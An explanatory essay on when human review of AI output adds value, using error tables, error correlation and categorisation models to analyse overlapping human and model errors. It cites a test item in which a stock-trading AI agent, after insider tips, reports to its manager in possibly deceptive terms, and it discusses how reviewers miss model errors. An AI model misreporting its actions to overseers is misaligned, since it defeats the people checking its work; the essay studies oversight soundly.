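# Are human and model errors different enough for human review to add value?

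## The question and how to count errors

In human review of AI output, a person checks a model's answer before anyone relies on it, in the hope that the person will notice when the model is wrong. How often the person notices an error depends on more than how good the person and the model each are.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked people and language models to judge the same material. In one item, an AI agent that trades shares buys stock after repeated insider tips. It then tells its manager that it had heard continued talk of a possible merger and had considered this without acting directly on the inside information. The judges had to decide whether this report was deceptive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, answered yes, while three people working without help all answered no. By the answer key, the people were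 right, because the report does disclose the part that the tip played. A reader may dispute the key, since the agent did buy the shares, but by that key a human check would have corrected the model on this item.

Over all 3,957 items in that study, the people were right on 62.5% and Sonnet on 65.3%. These two accuracies are not enough to tell whether human review would add value, because that depends on which items each gets wrong. If the people fail on the same items as Sonnet, they have no corrections to offer. If they fail on different items, they could correct many of Sonnet's errors, even though they are slightly less accurate overall.

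This matters for AI oversight because developers use human judgements to train models, evaluate them and monitor them in use (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). If the reviewers miss the same errors as the models, their approval is weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

### The four-cell table

Suppose a model and a person separately answer the same 100 questions. In this invented example, the model gets 80 right according to an answer key, and the person gets 70. Each question falls into one of four cells: both are right, only the model is right, only the person is right, or both are wrong.

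| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Person wrong** | 24 | 6 |

The 14 cases where only the person is right are the *opportunity*, because using the person's answer would correct a model error. The 24 cases where only the model is right are the *risk*, because using the person's answer would replace a correct one. Both terms come from Shi and colleagues. The 6 cases where both are wrong are the *joint error*, which choosing between the two answers cannot correct.

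Imagine a referee who picks the correct answer whenever either judge has it. The referee would get 56 + 14 + 24 = 94 questions right, a figure called the *oracle accuracy*. Nobody reaches it in practice, since the referee would need the answer key, but it sets an upper limit on the gain from choosing well between the judges. Here that limit is 14 points above the model alone.

The next table keeps the two accuracies and changes only the *error profile* of the person, that is, which cases the person gets wrong.

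| | Mostly separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 70 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 24 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 20 |
| Model's accuracy | 80 | 80 |
| Person's accuracy | 70 | 70 |
| Oracle accuracy | 94 | 80 |

In the right-hand column, the person gets wrong every question the model gets wrong, plus ten more. No rule for choosing between their answers can beat always taking the model's, because choosing the person's answer when the two disagree either replaces a correct answer with a wrong one or one wrong answer with another.

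A little algebra makes it clear why the accuracies could not reveal this. Let $A = 1$ when the model is right and $H = 1$ when the person is right, and let 0 stand for wrong. Write $\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0)$ for the opportunity and $R = \Pr(H=0, A=1)$ for the risk. The cases on which both are right count towards both accuracies, so they cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other:

$$\Pr(A=1) - \Pr(H=1) = R - \Omega.$$

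The gap between the accuracies therefore determines the difference between risk and opportunity, but not the size of either. In the example, the difference is 10 whether risk and opportunity are 24 and 14 or 10 and 0. The sizes matter because they determine how much the oracle gains. Its accuracy is $\Pr(A=1) + \Omega$, which equals $\Pr(H=1) + R$, so its gain over the better of the two judges is the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$. When the model is the better judge, as here, this gain equals the opportunity, $\Omega$.

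The opportunity is also just the model's error rate minus the joint error. Once the two accuracies are known, then, one further number settles the whole table, and with accuracies of 80 and 70 the joint error could lie anywhere from 0 to 20 cases. (The error correlation, which the next section takes up, is another way of expressing that missing number.)

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion using decision theory. They measure the value of information by how much it could lower a decision-maker's expected loss, and compare the value of a model's information alone with the value it adds for a person who already has information of their own. They prove that the ratio of the second value to the first can be anything from zero upwards, depending on the problem. It can exceed one, for example when two weak pieces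 of evidence for a rare disease justify treatment together but neither would alone.

### What counts as success

The desired result, in which the person and the model together do better than either alone, is called *complementarity*. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) requires the team's loss to be strictly smaller than both the person's and the model's. The loss need not be a count of errors. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues) uses an equivalent definition and allows any measure of performance.

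This is a demanding standard. Suppose the person in the example sees the model's answers and improves from 70 to 77. Amin and colleagues call this augmentation because the model has helped the person, but the model alone would have scored 80. According to Hemmer and colleagues, in the large majority of experiments with high-performing models, people did better with the model's help than without it, but still worse than the model alone.

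Hemmer and colleagues also qualify the idea of a ceiling. In their invented example of 25 decisions, the model makes 13 errors and the person makes 15, and both get 5 of the decisions wrong. The person could therefore correct 8 of the model's errors. Working together, they make 9 errors. They correct 3 of those 8 and 3 of the 5 that neither could solve alone, but they get 2 decisions wrong that the model had right. So the oracle accuracy is a limit only on choosing between two finished answers. People who discuss a case with a model, or who look again when their wrong answer contradicts the model's wrong answer, might in principle exceed it.

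### What real tables look like

Three studies from 2026 allow the same count on real data, including the study by Shi and colleagues. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared majority votes of recruited raters with GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, on 952 questions that ranged from science to the detection of deception. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained models with a majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The figures are percentages of cases.

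| | Both right | Only people right (opportunity) | Only model right (risk) | Both wrong (joint error) | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tasks, 3,957 items | 49.8 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 22.0 | 78.0 |
| Mixed tasks, 952 items | 41.0 | 8.9 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 77.8 |
| Management pitches, 89 items | 27.0 | 14.6 | 36.0 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

The joint error is about 22% in all three rows, presumably by coincidence. The opportunity is between 9% and 15%, so there are model errors for people to correct. But the risk is larger than the opportunity in every row, so always preferring the people's answer would have increased errors each time.

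But an average over a whole test set can hide large differences between kinds of cases. On the insider-trading reports, the people corrected Sonnet on 31 items and Sonnet would have corrected the people on 6. All 31 were honest reports that Sonnet had flagged as deceptive. Anyone who knew this in advance would have people judge the insider-trading reports, even though people are less accurate overall. The table for atypical cases, those unlike most of what a judge has seen before, may also be quite different from the average one.

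Two choices affect any such count. The first is whether "the person" is one reviewer or a group. All three rows above use the combined vote of several people, which raises accuracy. In the study by Jain and colleagues, where raters checked single sentences written by Google's Gemini model, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. A lone reviewer will therefore usually have less to offer than these tables suggest. The number of voters can also reverse a finding. Shi and colleagues discovered that leftover early data had given their unassisted group about seven answers per question on one test, compared with about three for the groups with AI assistance, and that this alone had made assistance look harmful on that test. They removed the extra data.

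The other choice is the answer key. An answer counts as right if it agrees with the key, and keys have faults. Shi and colleagues themselves mention an item in which a household robot must "slice the potato without guidance" and the official answer, that the robot should refuse, is debatable. In another of their tests, the key is whichever of two replies an earlier user preferred, but the judges did not see the preceding conversation, which that user had seen. A faulty key can make a good correction count as an error. It can also inflate the joint error, because a person and a model that are both correct will both count as wrong.

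### Three arrangements that people call review

So far the person and the model have answered separately. Actual review often works otherwise, and the word covers at least three arrangements.

In the first, the person and the model answer every case independently, and a fixed rule then *combines* their answers, for instance by averaging two price estimates or taking a confidence-weighted vote. The four-cell table describes exactly the inputs to such a rule. The drawback is that a person must work through every case.

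*Routing* takes less of the person's time. A rule decides for each case whether to use the person's answer or the model's, and it usually sends the person only the cases on which the model's confidence is low. Its accuracy is the model's accuracy, plus the opportunity cases sent to the person, minus the risk cases sent to the person. In the example with mostly separate errors, a rule that sends the person 30 cases, including 9 of the 14 opportunity cases and 4 of the 24 risk cases, reaches 80 + 9 − 4 = 85. Sending every case to the person gives 70, and tossing a coin for each case gives 75 on average. With shared errors, no routing rule can beat the model's 80.

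In the third arrangement, *approval*, the person sees the model's answer and accepts or overrules it. This is probably what most people picture when they hear that a human is "in the loop". Jain and colleagues separate it from the other two arrangements, which they group as "hybridization" because the raters work in isolation. Rastogi and colleagues draw a similar line between routing and collaboration by communication. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) contrasts an AI-first workflow, in which the person sees the recommendation before deciding anything, with an intermediate, human-first one, in which the person must commit to a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation. Earlier experiments found that the human-first order reduces overreliance, which is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong.

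The difference matters because the counts in the table change when the person sees the model's answers. In the example with mostly separate errors, the unaided person is right on 56 of the 80 cases that the model gets right and on 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Suppose that after seeing the model's answers, the person is right on 72 of the 80 but only 6 of the 20. The person's accuracy has risen from 70% to 78%, and a study that measured only this would report that the assistance works. But the opportunity has fallen from 14 cases to 6. Because the person makes the final decision, the final accuracy is also 78%, two points below the model's accuracy without a reviewer. For this reason, Shi and colleagues report human accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong.

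### What has to go right

Human review can add value only if the person is right on some cases where the model is wrong. How often this happens depends on which cases each gets wrong, and it limits how much choosing between their answers can improve on the model alone.

A person or a rule must also choose correctly between the two answers, but only someone with the answer key can tell which cell a question belongs in. If the questions in the example are yes-or-no questions, an observer without the key sees 62 agreements and 38 disagreements. The agreements include the 6 joint errors, which the observer can't detect. The model is right in 24 of the disagreements and the person in the other 14, but the observer can't tell which are which from the answers alone.

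Finally, the reviewer has to stay independent, at least enough to keep a correct answer after seeing the model's wrong one. Only this condition failed for the trading agent's report. The unaided raters were right and the model was wrong, and the model's confidence was low enough that a routing rule would have passed the item to a person under every confidence measure Shi and colleagues tried. But three other raters judged the same report with a list of candidate answers, each with a short rationale written by Sonnet. The list included the correct answer, but all three chose the wrong one, and they reported less confidence in their choice than the unaided raters had in the correct answer.

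## What probability theory says a second judge can add

Besides the two error rates, we need to know how often both judges are wrong on the same case. Statisticians usually express this joint error as a correlation. If we code each judge's wrong answers as 1 and right answers as 0, the *error correlation*, φ, is the correlation between the two sets of codes. It is 0 if the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model is, positive if the errors tend to fall on the same cases, and negative if they tend to fall on different ones.

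### From correlation to joint error

Write $p_1$ for the person's error rate, $p_2$ for the model's and $J$ for the joint error. Multiplying the two columns leaves a 1 only where both judges are wrong, so the average of the product is $J$. The covariance of the columns is this average minus the product of their separate averages, $J - p_1p_2$. A column of ones and zeros with average $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives

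$$J = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the excess due to correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to two language models that accept the same false claims, but it holds for any two judges.

It also helps explain why the joint error was about 22% in all three real comparisons in the previous section. On the safety tasks, chance alone would have produced a joint error of 13%, and φ is 0.39. On the mixed tasks, φ is 0.29. On the management pitches, φ is only 0.03 (a rough figure, with 89 pitches), because both judges were wrong so often that chance alone would have produced 21.7%. More accurate judges would have reduced the joint error on the pitches. On the safety tasks, a reviewer with the same accuracy but different errors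 would also have helped.

Whatever the correlation, $J$ cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, and two judges whose error rates add up to more than 1 must overlap somewhere. These are the Fréchet limits, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

$$\max(0,\ p_1+p_2-1)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min(p_1,p_2).$$

Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two judges who err on 10% and 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.5% of cases. With the same accuracies, both could err on as many as 5% of cases, ten times as many.

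A perfect chooser's gain over the better judge is the smaller of opportunity and risk, which equals $\min(p_1,p_2) - J$. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the gain is 4.5 percentage points if the errors are independent and zero if $J$ is at its upper limit of 5%.

### The same reviewer, a better model

Suppose a person errs on 20% of cases and φ is 0.2. If the model also errs on 20%, the joint error is

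$$0.2\times0.2 + 0.2\times0.4\times0.4 = 0.04 + 0.032 = 7.2\%.$$

Now replace the model with one that errs on only 2%, and leave the person and φ as they were:

$$0.2\times0.02 + 0.2\times0.4\times0.14 = 0.004 + 0.0112 = 1.52\%.$$

The model's error rate has fallen tenfold, and so has the chance term. But the correlation term has fallen less than threefold, because it depends on the model's standard deviation, which is roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate. Shared errors therefore make up a much larger share of the remaining errors.

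| Model's error rate | φ | Joint error | Opportunity | Risk | Model errors on which the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 7.2% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 64% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 1.52% | 0.48% | 18.48% | 24% |
| 20% | 0 | 4% | 16% | 16% | 80% |
| 2% | 0 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 19.6% | 80% |

In 10,000 cases, the better model makes 200 errors. With φ at 0.2, the person is right on 48 of those and wrong on 1,848 cases that the model got right. If their errors were independent, the person would be right on 160 of the 200, because the person's chance of being right would be 80% whether or not the model had failed.

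It would be a mistake to read the drop from 64% to 24% as a forecast, since a φ of 0.2 does not mean the same thing in both rows. The Fréchet limits also cap the correlation. When the model is the better judge, the highest possible value is

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}},$$

which is 1 when the error rates are equal and falls as they move apart. For error rates of 20% and 2% it is only 0.29. A φ of 0.2 is thus a fifth of the maximum in the first row and 70% of it in the second. (Once the model errs on less than about 1% of cases, a φ of 0.2 is impossible.) Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report φ as a fraction of its maximum, and error consistency, κ, is another way of adjusting for the accuracies. The fraction has a direct use here, because the person is right on a share of the model's errors equal to

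$$(1-p_1)\left(1-\frac{\varphi}{\varphi_{\max}}\right).$$

If the fraction had stayed at a fifth while the model improved, the person would still have been right on 64% of its errors.

Which of the two assumptions is closer to the truth depends on why the errors overlap. Suppose neither judge errs on the easy half of cases, while on the hard half each errs 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each then errs on 20% of all cases, the joint error is 8%, and φ is 0.25, even though the judges share no bias or blind spot. If the model improves until it errs on only 4% of the hard cases, φ drops to 0.07, but the person is still right on 60% of the model's errors. For φ to hold steady, the model's remaining errors would have to be concentrated in cases the person also gets wrong. That could happen, for example, if training removes the errors that people can spot and leaves the rest, but we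 can't tell from the formula whether it does.

### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

So far every error has counted the same. In oversight a missed error is often far worse. Say that letting a wrong answer through costs $L$, and that rejecting a right one costs $F$ in delay and rework. If $q$ is the probability that the person is right when the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, overruling the model pays on average when $qL > (1-q)F$, or

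$$q > \frac{F}{F+L}.$$

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, use the same threshold for investments. A project that costs $c$ and returns 1 if it succeeds is worth backing when its chance of success is at least $c$.

Always siding with the person beats using the model alone when the opportunity times $L$ exceeds the risk times $F$. When both judges err on 20% of cases, any $L$ larger than $F$ is enough. If the model errs on only 2% of cases, the person still errs on 20%, and φ is 0.2, a missed error has to be more than 38.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because the model is right in about 39 of every 40 disagreements. If their errors were independent, the threshold would fall to 12.25. For a reviewer who errs on 30% of cases but independently of the model, it would be 21. So when missed errors are bad enough relative to false alarms, it can make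 sense to prefer a less accurate reviewer whose errors differ more from the model's.

High stakes favour overruling the model in only one direction, though. Suppose the model labels actions as safe or unsafe, and missing an unsafe action is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer should flag an action the model has cleared if the chance that it is unsafe is above about 1%, but should clear an action the model has flagged only if they are more than 99% sure it is safe.

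Amin and colleagues use a rare-disease example to show how two weak signals can add up. One person in a thousand has the disease, and the doctor and the model each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. A second flag raises it to 83.1% if the errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy, but leaves it at 6.5% if the doctor and the model always flag the same people. By the cost condition, one flag justifies treatment only if missing the disease is at least 14 times as bad as treating a healthy person, while two independent flags justify it even if missing the disease is only a quarter as bad.

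### Why honest confidence is not enough

A reviewer who sided with the person only in the disagreements where the person was right would do much better than these break-even figures suggest. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that confidence, the obvious guide to those cases, cannot by itself guarantee even a modest result.

Peng and colleagues assume that the judges answer yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and that each judge is *calibrated*, so that of all the cases to which a judge gives a 70% chance of "yes", 70% are "yes". A fixed rule combines the probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or following the more confident judge. The rule's designer does not know how the judges' answers relate to each other. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst judge, whatever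 the cases are like. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same judge, except where another judge is completely certain.

A small invented example makes the problem visible.

| Number of cases | Person's probability of "yes" | Model's probability of "yes" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | No |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes in 2, no in 2 |

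Both judges are calibrated. Nine of the ten cases the person gives 0.9 are "yes", as are two of the five the person gives 0.4. The same is true of the model. Each alone gets 12 of the 15 cases right. But following the more confident judge gets only 11 right, and so does averaging, because the more confident judge is wrong in both cases where they disagree. A judge's 0.9 is accurate over all the cases that receive it, but not over those to which the other judge gives 0.4.

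The proof generalises this. Any rule that does not always follow the same judge must disagree with each judge in some cases. For each judge, Peng and colleagues construct cases in which disagreeing is a mistake, while keeping everyone calibrated. They then mix the cases until the rule does worse than every judge. This is a worst-case result, so a given team may still do well, but calibration does not guarantee it.

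The exception for certainty lets one judge decide every case except those where the other sees an obvious error. Peng and colleagues compare this to sports in which an automated system makes the line or offside calls it is certain of. Being 95% sure is not enough, and the judge who steps in must never be wrong when certain, a standard few human reviewers can meet.

They identify two ways around the theorem. One is independence, which makes majority votes work in Condorcet's jury theorem, a result on group decisions, but nobody can guarantee that a person and a model will be independent. The other is to use past cases with known answers to learn when to trust each judge. In the example, someone who had learned that a disagreement means "no" would get 13 of the 15 right, as many as a perfect chooser.

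Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examine what this second way demands of routing. The cost of a case is the loss of whichever judge answers it. To minimise errors, a router that sees the features $x$ of a case should therefore send it to the person when

$$\Pr(\text{person right}\mid x) > \max_y \Pr(y\mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the chance that the best possible guess from $x$ is correct. A person can pass this test only by knowing something that is not in $x$, as a doctor may after years of treating the same patient. But that hidden knowledge is also what makes routing difficult. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain kind of case, and that the person is right on 95% of those involving a familiar patient and 45% of the others, with half of each. A router that cannot tell them apart sees a person who is right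 70% of the time, sends everything to the model and gets 80%. One that could tell them apart would get 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router needs to know in enough detail where each judge is better, and they point out that a system with a full description of both judges could make the predictions itself.

### Is there a correlation above which nothing helps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that combining two judges' opinions can beat the better judge only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. Their theorem covers every rule for combining the two answers and the two levels of confidence. It uses signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of yes-or-no decisions. Each judge receives noisy evidence that tends to be higher when the correct answer is "yes", says "yes" if the evidence is above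 a cut-off, and is more confident the further the evidence is from the cut-off. For two equally accurate judges who are not much better than chance, the threshold is about equal to their accuracy. Two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time would probably gain nothing from combining their opinions if their errors correlated at 0.8, but could gain if the correlation were 0.4.

For equally good judges, this impossibility result does not follow from the model. The best rule there adds up the evidence of both judges, which amounts to taking the more confident answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the average evidence for "yes" and for "no", in units of the noise, $r$ the correlation between the two judges' noise, and $G$ the cumulative normal distribution. One judge alone is right with probability $G(d/2)$, and the pair with probability

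$$G\left(\frac{d}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}\right),$$

which is higher for every $r$ below 1. For the two radiologists, this comes to 83.0% with independent errors, 77.3% when the errors correlate at 0.4, and 75.2% at 0.8. The gain fades to almost nothing but does not stop at a threshold.

The paper's formulas also have problems. Its threshold formula is an approximation that a footnote restricts to judges near chance, yet the paper applies it to judges with 80% accuracy and gets a threshold of 0.8. The full formula gives 3.2, which no correlation can reach because the maximum is 1. The formula for the team's best accuracy gives 95.7% for two independent judges with 75% accuracy. Both judges would be wrong on 6.25% of cases, so even someone who always picked the right judge when they disagreed would reach only 93.75%.

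In the paper's data on 4,000 pairs of a person and an image classifier, pairs below the predicted threshold outperformed their better member by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Pairs above it gained an average of 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A gradual decline in the gain would explain these results as well as a threshold would.

In the same model, when the judges differ in ability, the weaker judge is useless only if $r$ exactly equals the weaker judge's $d$ divided by the stronger one's. The weaker judge's evidence should count in favour of its own conclusion if $r$ is lower than this, and against it if $r$ is higher, because the evidence then mostly reveals noise that has also misled the stronger judge. (Steyvers and colleagues derived a related bound on how far apart the two accuracies may be.) Using a second opinion in this way requires knowing the correlation.

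### A second judge of unknown quality

In Byun and Wilder's model, a person and an AI system each make a noisy forecast of some quantity θ. The person knows how good their own forecasts are and how the two sets of forecasts move together, which is easy to learn by asking the AI many questions. But the person does not know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder look for a rule that uses the AI and does at least as well as the person alone in every situation the person considers possible, and better in at least one.

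They prove that such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts have at least a minimum positive covariance with the truth and the two judges' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The rule removes from the AI's forecast whatever the person's forecast already predicts, then shifts the person's forecast by a small multiple of the remainder. Under these conditions the remainder points towards the truth on average, so a small adjustment in that direction is safe.

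With positively correlated errors, the guarantee needs more. Let $h$ be the person's forecast, δ the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the largest covariance between the two errors. A safe rule that gives the AI's forecast positive weight exists if and only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h\mid\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

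The fraction grows with the noise in the person's forecasts. So as the errors overlap more, the AI must be more accurate, or the person less accurate, for relying on the AI to be safe. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation. None of this applies if the person knows the full relationship between the forecasts and the truth, because any information the AI adds is then useful, whatever the correlation.

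"Complementarity" here means doing better than the person alone, which is a weaker requirement than doing better than both judges. Human review would also reverse the roles, with a model of known quality and a person whose added value is uncertain, but the proof works the same way.

Byun and Wilder then checked the correlation on real forecasts. On 43 survey experiments, where people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects, the errors had a correlation of 0.216. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between expert forecasters and GPT-5 was 0.963. They tried to lower the correlations with prompts that asked the model to correct for likely human mistakes, to reason differently or to ignore part of the background. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, when they told the model to go against typical forecasters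 on the survey experiments. It fell to −0.338 and the model's own error rose by about a quarter, but the combined forecast's error fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049.

The figure of 0.963 may be unreliable, because the raw human forecasts on ForecastBench have a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. Either these experts forecast remarkably badly or the data were matched or scored incorrectly. Unlike φ, this correlation also compares the signed gaps between forecast and outcome. When an event is hard to predict, two sensible forecasters will both be far from the outcome in the same direction. Part of the correlation therefore comes from chance, which no second judge could have corrected.

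The same applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. It also compared people with the models by topic. Before the release of ChatGPT, people's forecasts tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87, but afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Each figure rests on only five topics, so neither is strong evidence. Differences between forecasters do seem to be useful. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to groups of forecasting models because its predictions were less correlated with those of the others.

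Peng and colleagues favour learning the relationship from past cases, but this solution also has limits. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination of human and model forecasts on all survey topics but one, then applied it to the topic left out. On immigration attitudes, its squared error was about six times that of a combination fitted on the topic itself, though on gender norms it did slightly better. A rule learned on familiar cases may therefore fail on unfamiliar ones, and the familiar cases can't be used to tell whether it will.

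### New information minus misuse

A person who receives a model's answer has to weigh it, and may do so badly. Amin and colleagues separate the two effects. Compare the expected loss of a person who decides alone, at their best, with the loss of the same person after seeing the model's output. They prove that

$$\text{improvement} = \text{value of the new information} - \text{cost of misusing it}.$$

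The first term is what an ideal reasoner who knew everything the person knows would gain from the model's output, and it is never negative. The second measures how far the person's actual decisions are from the ideal reasoner's. If assistance makes people's decisions worse, the loss from misusing the output must have been larger than the gain from its information. The result holds for squared error and similar losses, but not in this form for a plain count of mistakes.

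Amin and colleagues study a misuse called correlation neglect, in which people treat the model's opinion as independent of their own when both rest partly on the same evidence. They picture the evidence as a pool of separate cues and define the *overlap* as the share of the model's cues that the person already has. A person who neglects the overlap counts the shared cues twice.

In one setting of their theoretical model, the person already knows two thirds of the predictive model's cues, and the predictive model's information is 0.3 times as precise as the person's. The person's expected squared error is 0.500 without the predictive model. Ideal use of its output would reduce the error to 0.491, but double-counting the shared cues raises it to 0.510, so the person would do better to ignore the output.

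A stronger model makes up for the double-counting. In the same setting, assistance starts to help once the model's information is about two thirds as precise as the person's. Once it is 1.11 times as precise, the model alone does better than the assisted person. The assisted person does better than both the unassisted person and the model alone only between those two points. If the person weighed the evidence correctly, there would be no upper limit, because they would add something whenever they knew anything that the model did not.

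## Prototype and exemplar models and their predictions for atypical cases

The formulas so far treat the overlap between two judges' errors as given. To predict where a person or an AI model will fail and the other won't, we need an account of how each reaches an answer. Psychologists have developed precise accounts of how people sort things into categories. Much review is sorting of this kind, such as deciding whether a report is deceptive or an action is safe.

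### Typicality

A robin is a more *typical* bird than a penguin, meaning that people consider it a better example of the category. They will say that a penguin is technically a bird, but not that a robin is. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1975) had 209 students rate the typicality of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, such as fruit, furniture and weapons, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one).

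In a later review, *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch (1978) reported that people agree strongly on how typical members are of a category, even when they dispute the category's boundaries. The more typical a member is rated, the more attributes it shares with other members of its category and the fewer it shares with members of neighbouring categories.

People are quicker to confirm that something belongs to a category when it is a typical member. This difference in speed between typical and atypical members is much larger in ten-year-olds than in adults, which suggests that children learn the typical members first. Adults who learn invented categories in the laboratory also master the typical members sooner, even when every member appears equally often. According to Smith, Osherson and colleagues, typicality ratings predict both how accurately and how quickly people categorise a case.

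Atypical cases can also be difficult because it is unclear whether they belong to the category. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students decided on two occasions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers the second time.

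This makes errors harder to count, because the answer key for a case like the bookends may be little more than one person's opinion. A reviewer who would answer differently next week is also making partly random errors. An AI model has no particular tendency to share these errors, so human and model errors can look usefully different even when the reviewer has no information that the model lacks.

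Rosch warned that we cannot infer what people keep in memory from the fact that they find some members of a category more typical than others. She called the idea of a single stored prototype a "convenient grammatical fiction" for most natural categories. The two main theories of what people store, the prototype and exemplar models, both predict that people will do well on typical cases, so experimenters need less typical cases to tell the theories apart.

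### Averages or remembered cases

According to the *prototype model*, which Stephen Reed set out formally in 1972, people average the members they have seen of each category and put a new case in the category whose average is nearest. The distance is the sum of the differences on each feature, and some features may count for more than others.

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people can classify a new case without using a category's average. In their theory, the first *exemplar model* to become widely used, a new case reminds people of similar cases, and these determine how they classify it. People also classify a category's average member well when they have never seen it before. Medin and Schaffer's explanation is that the average member usually resembles many remembered members of its own category and few of any other.

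They also assumed that similarities multiply across features. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but people don't classify it as one, because a single large difference brings the product close to zero. One close match therefore matters more than several moderate ones. Suppose each difference between two cases multiplies their similarity by 0.3. One remembered case that differs from a new case on one feature and another that differs on three contribute a total of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. Two remembered cases that each differ on two features contribute only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although the average number of differences is the same.

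Medin and Schaffer illustrate this with six figures that vary in colour, form, size and position. If we write each feature as 1 or 0, category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The most common value of every feature is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the prototypes are 1111 and 0000, and the prototype model treats them as equally easy. The exemplar model treats 0000 as harder, because its nearest neighbour is 0001, the exception in A, while the nearest neighbour of 1111 is in its own category. If each differing feature multiplies similarity by 0.3, the model classifies 1111 correctly 88% of the time and 0000 78% of the time. So in an exemplar model, an exception can cause errors on ordinary cases that resemble it.

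Medin and Schaffer tested for such effects in four experiments with geometric forms and drawings of faces. In each, the exemplar theory fitted people's answers better than theories that simply add up the evidence from each feature, such as the prototype model.

Robert Nosofsky later generalised the theory to features that vary by degree. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, give both models in their modern form. The distance between a new case $x$ and a remembered case $y$ is a weighted sum of their differences,

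$$d(x,y)=\sum_j w_j\,|x_j-y_j|,$$

where the weight $w_j$ is the share of attention that feature $j$ gets. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as $e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$. The exemplar model sums the similarities over the remembered members of each category and turns the two sums into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{A}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}e^{-c\,d(x,a)}}{\sum_{a\in A}e^{-c\,d(x,a)}+\sum_{b\in B}e^{-c\,d(x,b)}}.$$

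The prototype model replaces each sum with one term, the similarity to the category's average $m$:

$$\Pr(\text{A}\mid x)=\frac{e^{-c\,d(x,m_A)}}{e^{-c\,d(x,m_A)}+e^{-c\,d(x,m_B)}}.$$

$c$ is the judge's *sensitivity*. Each extra unit of distance multiplies similarity by $e^{-c}$, which is 0.05 when $c$ is 3 and 0.61 when $c$ is 0.5, so a judge with a higher $c$ draws finer distinctions. Medin and Schaffer's multiplication is a special case of this formula, because adding distances in the exponent multiplies the similarities.

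Neither formula is specific to human minds. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes both as ways of estimating how probable each possible case is within a category. The prototype model assumes a curve of fixed shape and estimates where its centre lies. The exemplar model puts a small bump on every remembered member and adds the bumps together. The fixed curve takes few examples to learn but can't change shape to fit an atypical member, whereas the sum of bumps can fit almost any pattern, given enough examples.

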